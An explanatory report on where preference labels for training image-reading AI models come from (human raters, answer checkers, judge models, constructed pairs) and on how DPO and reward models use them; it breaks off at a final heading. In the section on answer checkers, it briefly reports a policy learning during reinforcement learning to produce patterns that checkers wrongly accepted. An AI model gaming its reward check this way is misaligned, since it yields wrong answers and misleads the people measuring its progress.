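# Automatically Derived Preference Labels and Human Annotation in Training Multimodal Models

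## What is a preference label, and who or what supplies it?

Multimodal models are AI systems that take images, video or audio as well as text, and most of them answer in text. Developers train them in stages. A model learns first from large collections of images paired with text, then from examples of questions with good answers. In a later stage, developers give it two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey of the field by An, Lu and colleagues (2026), describes this stage as a calibration of behaviour. It teaches the model which outputs to prefer on grounds such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, but adds little to the range of inputs the model can take. For models that read images, a central aim has been to reduce hallucination, meaning statements about something that is not in the image.

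A preference label records which of two responses is better. The two responses and their label make a preference pair, in which the better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) represents a pair as an image, a question, two answers and a label that takes one of two values, depending on which answer is better. The label is therefore a single bit, and it doesn't record why one answer is preferred or how strongly.

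In an example adapted from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a photograph shows two brown horses beside a red fence, and the question is what colour the fence is. Response A reads "The two brown horses are standing beside a red fence." Response B replaces "red" with "blue". A is chosen and B is rejected.

### Four sources for the same label

A human rater can look at the photograph, read both responses and pick A. The choice depends on which quality the rater's instructions prioritize. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if there was a tie. Under that rule, a dull but accurate response beats a lively one with an invented detail. A human label can also come from editing. In *RLHF-V*, Yu,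 Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct the hallucinated parts of a response, then paired the corrected version with the original. An annotator who receives response B would change "blue" to "red". Unlike a choice between two flawed responses, the edit shows what the right answer is.

A correctness label requires a dataset that already records the answer to the question, such as "red". A program compares each response with this reference answer. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to reason first and then finish with a line that begins "Final Answer". Responses whose last line matches the reference answer can be labeled "chosen", and those that do not match or give no clear final answer can be labeled "rejected". Nobody looks at the photograph at this stage, and any human work took place earlier,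 when someone wrote the reference answer.

For a judge label, a second model reads the question and the responses, usually with the image, and rates or compares the responses. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to rate each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. They averaged the three ratings and paired any two responses with different averages, so four responses to one question gave up to six pairs. If a judge mistakes the red fence for a blue one, the label is reversed. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge cannot reliably grade answers to a question it cannot answer itself, and they give their judge the reference answer. The resulting label is as similar to a correctness label as it is to a judgment made without the reference answer.

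The fourth kind, a constructed label, follows from how someone made the pair. In the horse example, a program takes a caption from the web, swaps one colour word and records the original as chosen. The label exists before anyone compares the two captions, and it is right as long as the original caption was. Wang and colleagues use a different construction for questions without a clear answer. They cut a model's response in half and have the model finish it again without the image. They label the original response as chosen, assuming that the model will invent more when it can't see the image. The original may also contain errors, as long as it contains fewer than the new version.

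All four sources rank A above B, but they would treat some other pairs differently. Suppose, for example, both responses say the fence is red and the second adds a third horse. The table shows how each source would treat that pair and the main weakness that Zhang and colleagues find in each approach.

| Source of the label | Red fence against blue fence | Both say red, one adds a third horse | Main weakness |
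|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | Prefers red | Rejects the extra horse, if the rater notices it | Slow and costly; raters are inconsistent |
| Check against the reference answer | Prefers red | No pair, because both answers match | Errors on the way to the answer go unpunished |
| Judge model | Prefers red, if it perceives the colour correctly | Rejects the extra horse, if it counts correctly | Favours certain positions or styles; unreliable without a reference answer |
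| Construction of the pair | Prefers the undamaged original | Rejects the extra horse, if someone inserted it on purpose | A model can learn the traces of the editing |

"Automatic labels" is thus a name for at least three procedures, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

### From a label to a score

Training needs numbers, and a label gives only an order. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two sides. It gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, the probability that A beats B is

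P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal.

The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled outcome:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose that a model scores the red-fence response at 2 and the blue-fence response at 1. The difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 that red wins, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69. If red scored 1 and blue scored 2, the model would give the labelled outcome a probability of 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. The pressure to change the scores is proportional to the probability the model put on the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last.

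The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss. The constant added to both scores can also vary from prompt to prompt. The scores therefore can't be used to compare a response about the horses with a response about another photograph, even if both score 0.8.

When raters disagree, training with this formula favours a smaller gap between the scores. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by 1. If a procedure gives the same label every time, as swapping a colour word does, training keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as it continues. The loss does not depend on where the label came from. If a judge misread the colour and marked the blue-fence response as chosen, a model with the right scores of 2 and 1 would incur the loss of 1.31, and training would move it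 towards preferring that response.

### Three uses of preference pairs

The first use is to train a reward model, which scores responses. Developers commonly start from an existing multimodal model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For each pair of responses, they feed in the image and the question with each response, compute the Bradley–Terry loss from the two scores, and adjust the model to lower it. The trained model can then score responses that nobody has labelled. Other reward models write a critique or a verdict.

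That makes the reward model useful for reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a question, and the reward model scores the answer. Training shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. It therefore also passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. Sun and colleagues found in early trials that their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers, so they gave the reward model extra facts, such as captions of the image.

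A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) ran an early multimodal trial of the method in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, sampling 16 or 64 image descriptions at a time. Choosing the best of 64 cut their main model's hallucination rate by 55% in human evaluation. The policy must generate N responses for every one delivered, and a larger N gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response.

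The second use skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the reinforcement learning problem just described. The best policy for a given reward, under the penalty for straying, has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

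r = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, given the image and the question, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The last term is the same for both responses of a pair. It drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference and leaves the DPO loss:

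loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write the red-fence response and half as likely to write the blue-fence one. With β at 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, and the loss has fallen to 0.63. According to *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model and protects its general abilities, while a small β gives the preferences more weight but risks overfitting.

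The DPO loss depends on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it falls even if both become less likely, provided that the rejected one declines faster. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with DPO alone on large preference datasets could become repetitive and fail to produce sensible reasoning, and they added another loss that trains the model to generate the chosen response.

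The third use of preference labels is to test reward models. A reward benchmark is a set of labelled pairs kept out of training, and the usual measure is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing scores 50%. The test sets are fairly small. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs and MM-RLHF-RewardBench has 170, so a single pair in the latter changes the score by 0.6 percentage points. This measure treats the labels as correct, so if 5% of them are wrong, a reward model that always prefers the better response scores only 95%.

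The label determines what counts as good, and it applies to every difference between the two responses. Yu and colleagues, in their analysis for RLHF-V, divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected response into three parts: the behaviour people want, superficial features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Training uses only the combined difference. In the fence pair, that difference is a single colour word. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, correct descriptions written by a weaker model, so the chosen responses had GPT-4's style as well as the right facts. Under DPO, the trained model's fluency declined rapidly and it began repeating the same words. The problem went away when the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite both responses in each pair.

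### How automatic labels came in

Developers had trained text-only models on human comparisons for several years before researchers applied the method to images in 2023. For the early datasets, paid annotators looked for hallucinations. In August, Gunjal and colleagues published 16,000 image descriptions in which ten trained annotators had marked passages as accurate, inaccurate or a matter of interpretation. This dataset did not yet contain preference pairs. In September, Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained on 10,000 human comparisons that cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. In December, Yu and colleagues collected corrections to responses for only 1,400 prompts for RLHF-V. They chose corrections because raters usually could not agree on an overall ranking of two long responses that each had merits and flaws.

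Automatic signals were present almost from the start. LLaVA-RLHF itself penalised the policy when its answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice training question differed from the recorded answer. In November 2023, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the detailed human annotations from Visual Genome, an image collection, and had it find and correct hallucinations in model responses, with no new human labelling. A month later, Li and colleagues trained *Silkie* using GPT-4V's ratings of responses to 80,000 instructions. They considered human annotation infeasible at that scale and cumbersome because the judgements were subjective, but they did check GPT-4V against three people on 100 comparisons and found average agreement of 83.1%.

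By November 2024, preference labels covered reasoning as well as hallucination. To compare two reasoned answers, a human rater has to follow both chains of argument, and Wang and colleagues cited that effort as a reason to automate. Their dataset, MMPR, has about 2.5 million pairs with correctness labels and another 750,000 with constructed labels, together more than two thousand times the number of prompts in RLHF-V. Human comparisons have not reached that scale. *MSRL* (2026) still describes annotating large new multimodal preference datasets as "prohibitively expensive", and proposes training a reward model mostly on preferences about text before using the few labelled pairs that include images.

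## How is a question-answer benchmark turned into preference pairs?

A question-answer dataset contains images, questions and reference answers but no responses, so a model has to write both responses in each pair before the pair can be labeled. Wang and colleagues' pipeline for MMPR samples responses from a model and labels them through a simple comparison of their answers with the reference answers.

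### From one question to a pair

A benchmark item might pair a bar chart of a shop's yearly sales with the question "How many more bicycles did the shop sell in 2019 than in 2018?" and the reference answer 15. The developers sample several reasoned responses from a multimodal model, with enough randomness that they differ. Of eight responses, five might end with 15, two might end with 25 because the model misread a bar, and one might hit the length limit before giving an answer.

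A program puts the five matches into a positive set and the other three responses into a negative set, then draws a chosen response from the first and a rejected one from the second. This question could supply up to 5 × 3 = 15 pairs, so a dataset can hold many more pairs than questions.

What the label favours in each of the 15 pairs depends on why the response was rejected. If the response misread a bar, the label favours reading the chart correctly. The unfinished response may have read the chart correctly, so pairs that reject it favour finishing in the required format. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a multimodal model from ByteDance, separates these cases by ranking correct, well-formatted responses first, wrong but well-formatted ones second, and wrong ones that ignore the format last.

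MMPR's roughly 2.5 million correctness pairs come from existing datasets covering science questions (such as AI2D and ScienceQA), charts and maps (ChartQA, MapQA), mathematics with a lot of geometry (GeoQA+, Geometry3K), and images that contain text (TextVQA, InfoVQA). Wang and colleagues also collected general questions about photographs and questions about scanned documents, but used those only for constructed pairs.

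Datasets such as VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, were left out of the correctness pipeline because simple rules match their answers badly. The reference answer in VQAv2 is a single word or short phrase. If it is "dog", then "puppy" and "The animal on the sofa is a dog." both fail the match and go into the negative set. The program could then pair one of them with a response whose final answer is exactly "dog", and training would lower the probability of a correct answer because of its wording.

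### Matching by rule and by model

Rule-based checkers also make mistakes on answers that are easier to match. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used ones on text-only mathematics. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, collected two responses to each question, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which responses matched the reference answer. GPT-4o's decisions agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, which is the same angle, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. They also missed a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the questions that have complicated answers.

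*TinyV* (2025) traces most such failures to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. Small differences in checker settings also matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, describes an audit that tested four checker configurations on the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers. The strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a checker were correct.

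For preference pairs, the damage depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of responses that are correct and r the share of correct responses that the checker recognises, and suppose that it never accepts a wrong answer. The negative set then contains p(1 − r) correct responses and 1 − p wrong ones, as shares of all responses, so the fraction of "rejected" responses that are really correct is

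p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

With r at 0.86, this comes to 12% when the model is right half the time and 56% when it is right nine times in ten, so the same checker is tolerable on hard questions but very poor on easy ones. The formula is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that correct responses fail the match at random. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that failures cluster by question, and a question whose correct responses all fail the match produces no pair.

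A model can instead compare the response with the reference answer, given the question, and judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. This handles "puppy" and "3 hours", but the model can also accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

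Huang and colleagues combined the two by running the rules first and sending only the responses they rejected to a model. This raised the share of correct answers recognised by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%. They also found that some checkers became easier to fool after training for the task, even though they scored better on fixed examples. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to produce patterns that these checkers wrongly accepted. This is less of a risk for preference pairs sampled before training, because the policy cannot adapt those responses to the checker as it learns.

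The choice of checker depends largely on the type of answer. *StructVRM* (2025) uses exact matching for multiple-choice and similarly structured questions, and a model for answers that have several parts or can be phrased in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model checker mattered most when the answers to the training questions were hard to verify.

ByteDance uses both methods in Seed1.5-VL. To make preference data for the reward model, it has existing multimodal models check responses against the reference answer. For reinforcement learning on science and mathematics questions, it uses a program that converts the answer into a symbolic expression and compares it with the reference. It removes questions that have several parts or whose reference answers are complex phrases, so that the program only has to check answers it can handle. MMPR excludes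 general photographs for the same reason. In both cases, the dataset can cover only subjects whose answers the rule can check.

### Pairs made from short answers

If the reference answer is a single option or number, developers can skip the sampling. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) did this for 1,200 of the 5,211 pairs in its reward benchmark. It took questions about images from three public datasets, recorded the correct option or count as chosen, and generated a wrong one as rejected. For a question about the number of chairs in a photograph, "4" might be chosen and "5" rejected. It treated yes-or-no questions about hateful memes the same way.

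This method takes very little work. Every question yields a pair, and no response can fail the match because of its wording. The label is as reliable as the dataset's answer key. Since both responses have the same length and style, a reward model can rank the correct "4" above "5" only by getting the count right or by chance.

However, the pair shows only which answer is correct. It has no reasoning that could contain a mistake and no long description that could contain an invented detail. Training a policy on it would raise the probability of "4" relative to "5" without showing how to count the chairs. The wrong answer may also be one that no model would give. If the rejected count is 40, a reward model can rank the pair correctly while making little use of the image. Pairs sampled from a model contain mistakes that the model makes.

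Some long outputs can be checked without matching words. For part of their coding section, Yasunaga and colleagues used screenshots of equations, tables and algorithms, together with the LaTeX code that produces them. The dataset's own code is the chosen response. A model writes a second version, which a program compiles into an image. If that image's similarity to the original is below 0.7, the model's version becomes the rejected response. The check compares images rather than code, so a version written differently from the original can still pass.

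### Which questions yield a pair?

Sampling produces a pair only if at least one response is right and at least one is wrong. Suppose that the model answers a given question correctly with probability p, and the developers draw K responses independently. All K are right with probability p^K, and all K are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. These two outcomes cannot happen together, so the chance of getting at least one usable pair is

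1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance that one response is right (p) | 4 responses | 10 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 59% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 40% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 10% | 28% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question that the model gets right 1% of the time yields as few preference pairs as one that it gets right 99% of the time. Sampling more responses helps, but the number needed grows large as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, it takes 69 responses for an even chance of at least one mistake.

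The share of questions that produce a preference pair depends on how a model's errors are spread across the dataset, as well as on its average accuracy. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, drawing ten samples per question produces a pair for about 40% of the questions. If it always answers 95% of the questions correctly and always fails the other 5%, its average accuracy is the same but no question produces a pair. For the knowledge and mathematics parts of their benchmark, Yasunaga and colleagues drew ten responses per question, using fairly demanding questions and models available in December 2024. They discarded 20% of the questions because all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong.

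A dataset therefore stops yielding pairs as models master it. By 2025, models already scored highly on several of MMPR's sources. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model in *InternVL3* (2025), a report on a family of open multimodal models, scored 85.2% and 92.6% on two versions of AI2D, a test on science diagrams.

An imperfect checker can hide this decline by inflating the number of pairs. If a model is right 95% of the time and the checker recognises 86% of correct answers, only 82% of the responses appear correct. Ten samples then seem to produce a usable pair for 87% of the questions, compared with 40% with a perfect checker. But if the checker's failures are random, about 73% of the responses in the negative set are correct.

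Multiple-choice questions can yield preference pairs even when the model is only guessing. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so ten samples per question yield a pair for 94% of questions. The chosen response then contains reasoning that reached the right letter by luck. Seed1.5-VL's developers removed the options from multiple-choice questions in their reinforcement learning data, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

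### What builders do when pairs run out

One approach is to use questions of moderate difficulty. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, the developers collected more than a million science and mathematics problems with images and sampled 16 responses to each. They dropped every question that the model never answered correctly or answered correctly more than 75% of the time. A question with no correct responses may be too hard or may have a wrong reference answer. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, or from the text and a caption, because training on those would reward the model for ignoring the image.

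The same filter is useful in reinforcement learning that doesn't use preference pairs. A common method there compares each response to a question with the average of its group, so a group whose responses are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. *MM-Eureka* (2025) removes questions that produce such groups during multimodal training. In a comparison run without the filter, accuracy rose at first and then fell towards zero.

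Filtering leaves fewer questions, so dataset builders also look for new ones. Seed1.5-VL's developers generated more than 20,000 visual puzzles with solutions. Synthetic puzzles have exact answers and can be made harder as models improve, but they cover a narrow range of what people ask about images.

Another approach is to supply the missing half of the pair. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes 50,000 pairs built from datasets, including MMPR, that already contain correct responses. The developers kept those responses and sampled new wrong ones from open models such as Qwen2.5-VL 72B. If every response to a question is good, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the image and have the same model answer again, expecting a worse response. If every response is bad, they have a stronger model write a better one using the reference answer. This step increased their dataset from 355,000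 pairs to 405,000 before a later check removed some. It keeps questions that plain sampling would discard, but the rejected response may contain errors that the model makes only when the image is noisy.

Later MMPR sets were smaller and more selective. *InternVL3* used about 300,000 samples built on the data and pipeline of version 1.2, with responses from models of three sizes. *InternVL3.5* (2025) reports about 200,000 pairs in version 1.2, but Zhang and colleagues drew 337,000 pairs from it at random for a comparison, so the figure of 200,000 must describe a subset or a different release. All three figures are far below the original 2.5 million.

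InternVL3.5 used the pairs for a first round of training. It then used the stored responses to estimate how hard each question was, and kept questions for which between 20% and 80% of the responses were correct. Adding some questions from newer datasets produced MMPR-Tiny, a set of about 70,000 questions for a second round of reinforcement learning. That round needs no preference pairs, because each new response receives its own reward. Reusing stored responses avoids extra sampling, but the difficulty estimates can go out of date, because a question that an older model answered correctly half the time may be trivial for its successor.

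### One model or several?

Pooling responses from different models seems like an easy way to get more pairs. Suppose a strong model answers a question correctly 95% of the time and a weak one 50%. Ten responses from the strong model give a usable pair 40% of the time, while five from each model give one about 98% of the time.

The drawback is that a response's label is now predictable from which model wrote it. When a pair has one response from each model and exactly one is right, the strong model wrote the right one about 95% of the time. A reward model could score very well on those pairs by recognising the strong model's style, without looking at the image. Zhang and colleagues see this risk in MM-RLHF, a dataset in which people ranked responses from a fixed set of models, because the chosen responses often came from the better ones. The shortcut comes from how the responses were collected,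 so it can affect human labels as well as automatic ones.

Sampling both responses from one model removes most of the stylistic differences between the chosen and rejected responses. For each knowledge or mathematics question, Yasunaga and colleagues picked one model at random and took both responses from it, so that the pair would differ in correctness and not in style. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a pool of six models. Style still varies from pair to pair across the dataset. Some differences also remain within pairs, since a model may write more hesitantly or at greater length when it is about to get the answer wrong.

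Another reason to sample from the policy being trained is that the rejected responses then contain its own mistakes. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* describes 10,000 pairs aimed at the weaknesses of the model in training, alongside the 50,000 pairs with wrong answers from other models. *InternVL3* pools responses from its 8-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter models and trains every size on the same set. This avoids sampling separately for each size, but the smallest model learns partly from errors that only a larger one would make.

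### Video and audio questions

The matching step doesn't use the image, so the pipeline works for any input that comes with a question and a reference answer. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to video. Models write step-by-step responses to questions about a clip, another model checks the final answers against the reference, and one correct and one incorrect response form a pair. The training data also go through an automated quality check, while three human annotators apply the same criterion to the accompanying test set.

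*PaMi-VDPO* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no match with a score. A model answers questions about altered versions of a video clip, and GPT-4o rates how well each answer agrees with the reference. Answers that score above 4 can serve as the chosen response in a pair, and those below 3 as the rejected one. The method leaves out answers in between, which avoids labels that depend on small differences in rating. The pairs are partly constructed because the clips have been altered, but the responses are still ranked by their agreement with the reference answer.

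The same steps could work for a question about a sound recording. A rule can match the answer to "How many times does the bell ring?" But "What is making the noise?" has the synonym problem again because "siren" and "ambulance" might both be right, so checking the answer would require a model or a list of acceptable answers.

### When training questions are also test questions

Preference pairs often come from the same datasets that researchers use to measure progress. *InternVL3* reports results on AI2D, ChartQA, TextVQA and InfoVQA, and all four are also sources for MMPR. Such datasets usually have separate training and test questions, so the model did not necessarily train on the test questions. But the two sets resemble each other in subject, format and style of answer, so a higher score may partly reflect familiarity with the dataset and is weaker evidence of improvement on other kinds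 of images and questions.

Direct overlap is more serious, particularly for reward models. *Multimodal RewardBench* takes its questions from public benchmarks, including MathVista for mathematics and MMBench for general image questions. A reward model trained on pairs built from the same questions can favour the right answer from memory. Short-answer pairs are the most vulnerable, because the model only needs to recall that the answer is "4".

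Before training, Zhang and colleagues removed samples that overlapped with their test benchmarks. Seed1.5-VL checked its synthetic puzzles against existing puzzle benchmarks. A search for identical questions would miss some overlaps, because the same photograph can appear in two datasets with different questions, and removing the options from a multiple-choice question changes its text. A thorough check therefore has to compare the images as well.

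Training data can also overlap between a policy and the model that scores it. InternVL3 improved its answers with best-of-N, using VisualPRM as the scorer. VisualPRM was trained on questions from MMPR v1.2, and the policy was trained on preference pairs from the same collection. If a reference answer in that collection is wrong, both models may have learned the same error, and the scorer will then tend to give the policy's wrong answer a high score.

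## How are pairs made when there is no single answer to check?

A prompt such as "Describe this photograph" has no reference answer for a program to match. Two good descriptions of horses by a fence may share few words, while a good description and a bad one may differ only in the colour of the fence. Dataset builders therefore need another way to decide which response is better. Some produce one of the two responses in a way that should make it worse, which gives a constructed label. Others collect finished responses and score them with a model or a formula. Every method depends on an assumption that nobody checks for each pair, and some assumptions are much safer than others.

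### Damaging a good caption

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues start from 70,000 detailed captions of web images and keep each original as the chosen response. A program edits the caption in one of four ways to make the rejected response. The table shows how often each edit occurs in a set of 15,000 pairs and how it changes the caption's length.

| Edit | What the program does | Share of pairs | Length compared with the original |
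|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Changes a colour, number, size or spatial word | 65% | Same |
| Splice | Keeps the opening and adds the end of another image's caption | 17% | 18% shorter |
| Shuffle | Reorders the sentences and drops about 30% of them | 10% | 31% shorter |
| Replacement | Uses the whole caption of another image | 8% | 10% longer |

The program needs no model to make these edits, and one processor core can produce 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds. A similar method works for models that generate images. The program changes "pizza" to "apple" in the prompt, and an image generator draws both versions from the same random starting point.

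The label is right if the edit makes the caption worse. But a substitution can improve the caption, for example by changing "red" to "blue" when the fence is blue. A shuffled caption may contain no false statements, so its label favours complete, well-ordered descriptions rather than accurate ones.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs with a human caption as the chosen response and a model's caption of the same image as the rejected one. It picked the better response in only 36% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. When it had to choose among captions written by a model, its picks had more hallucinations than random picks would. It had learned to tell human writing from model writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote both responses. Making the rejected caption by changing one word of the chosen one keeps the author, length and style the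 same.

### What the edits teach

Li and colleagues also worked out what an ideal reward model would learn from such pairs. If it could give any score to any response, the best score would be

s(response) = (1/β) × log( p(response) / q(response) ) + C.

Here p is the probability of the response among original captions for the image, and q is its probability among damaged ones. β is a fixed number that scales the scores during training, and C is a constant. A response therefore scores high if it is much more common among the originals than among the damaged copies.

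Suppose only two captions of the horse photograph are possible, and 80% of the originals correctly say the fence is red while 20% say it is blue. The edit always swaps the colour, so 20% of the damaged copies say red and 80% say blue. With β at 1 and C at 0, the red caption scores log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the blue one scores −1.39. The red caption therefore scores 2.77 higher, even though a fifth of the labels are backwards.

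The formula implies that the choice of edits defines the reward. If the program changes only colours, a wrong count in the original, such as three horses instead of two, remains after the edit. The wrong count is then equally common among originals and damaged copies, so it has no effect on the ideal score. Training on those pairs therefore doesn't teach a reward model to penalise miscounting.

When whole captions are taken from other images, q is instead how common the caption is across all images, so the score measures how strongly the caption is associated with the given image. A caption about horses and a fence scores well on a photograph of them. But if captions are equally accurate for every kind of image, accuracy cancels out of the ratio, and the red and blue captions get the same score. A reward model trained only on such pairs got 99% of similar pairs right but did slightly worse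 on Multimodal RewardBench than the same model without this training.

In another test, Li and colleagues ranked their edits by how much each one lowered the match between caption and image, as scored by an older model called CLIP. They trained one reward model on the top quarter and another on the bottom quarter. The two models' scores differed by less than a point on Multimodal RewardBench but by 6.4 points on the hallucination questions of VL-RewardBench. The quarters may differ in where the edits fall as well as in how visible they are, because CLIP processes only the start of a long caption and many edits came later.

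The formula describes an ideal case. Training compares captions in groups of eight pairs, with every chosen caption set against every rejected one. The formula applies only to the 56 of these 64 comparisons that involve captions from different pairs. The other eight compare a caption with its own damaged copy, and including them reduces the gap in the two-caption example from 2.77 to 2.40. The formula also holds only if any damaged caption could have been an original for the same image, which is not true of a caption about something else entirely. The real reward model is also much simpler than the ideal one, with a single layer of weights on top of a frozen multimodal model.

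Even the ideal score measures only how little a response resembles a damaged caption, not how wrong the response is. In one test, the trained models ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not pick out the most truthful of 16 captions a model wrote for the same photograph.

### Taking the image away

A model can also produce the worse response itself if it answers without seeing the image properly. In Wang and colleagues' version, Dropout Next-Token Prediction (DropoutNTP), the model rewrites the second half of its response without the image.

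In one example, the question is where the woman in a picture is. Both responses begin by saying that she is in a public park and pointing to the grass, trees and benches. The original then describes a bench that appears to be made of wood or metal, with a decorative back. The version written without the image instead says that a private garden or a library would be less likely to have a shared bench. It still concludes that she is in a park, because the first half already stated the answer. The preferred response is therefore the one that uses details from the picture, even though both give the same answer.

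The assumption that the model invents more without the image is plausible for a description, but less so if the second half only draws a conclusion from facts stated in the first. Wang and colleagues often have the model begin with background knowledge or a description of the image. They say this gives the model something to work from, which improves the rejected responses and keeps the gap in quality from becoming too large. The chosen responses are still longer, averaging 211 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 171 for the rejected ones, so a model could learn to prefer longer responses.

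To test the method, Wang and colleagues took the prompts and chosen responses from RLAIF-V, a preference dataset, and replaced only the rejected responses. They compared DropoutNTP's rejected responses with RLAIF-V's originals and with those from POVID, SeVa and STIC, three earlier methods that rely at least partly on distorted images. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, InternVL2-8B, on each version. The table shows how often the trained models hallucinated on two benchmarks.

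| Source of the rejected responses | Object HalBench: responses with a hallucinated object | Object HalBench: object mentions that are hallucinated | MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4% | 8.7% | 40.6% |
| POVID | 10.5% | 5.5% | 38.5% |
| STIC | 9.4% | 5.3% | 37.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 4.6% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3% | 3.9% | 32.3% |
| DropoutNTP | 7.6% | 4.1% | 31.3% |

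DropoutNTP and RLAIF-V performed almost equally well. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and the difference between them there is only one answer. Both did clearly better than the three methods that use distorted images. Wang and colleagues reviewed samples by hand and concluded that distorting images is a poor way to produce rejected responses. Most models have trained on clean images and on text alone, but not on distorted images, so their answers to those become much worse. A rejected response that is obviously bad teaches the model little about the mistakes it normally makes.

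DropoutNTP also used fewer tokens per pair than RLAIF-V's method, 571 compared with 993. The researchers measured this on M3CoT, a dataset of reasoning questions with images, rather than on the prompts in the table. The token counts could differ for long descriptions, which contain more statements for RLAIF-V's method to check.

### Checking one claim at a time

RLAIF-V is a later project from the group behind RLHF-V. According to Wang and colleagues, it gets its labels by having a model split each response into small claims and verify each one separately. The caption about the blue fence contains at least four claims: there are two horses, they are brown, they are beside a fence, and the fence is blue. If only the last claim fails and every claim in the red-fence caption passes, the red-fence caption becomes the chosen response.

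The method assumes that a model can answer several small questions more reliably than it can judge a whole description. That seems reasonable, since a question like "Is the fence blue?" directs the model to one part of the image. The method also works on responses that a model wrote normally, so the rejected ones contain mistakes that models actually make. But the quality of the labels is still limited by the model that does the checking. RLAIF-V uses openly available models for this, and Zhang and colleagues argue that their limited abilities lower the quality of the data.

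Counting failed claims can also favour responses that say less. A response with three correct claims would be chosen over one with eleven correct claims and one wrong one, even though a user who asked for a detailed description would probably prefer the longer response. Using the share of failed claims instead makes the penalty smaller, but the shorter response would still be chosen.

### Comparing responses with human descriptions

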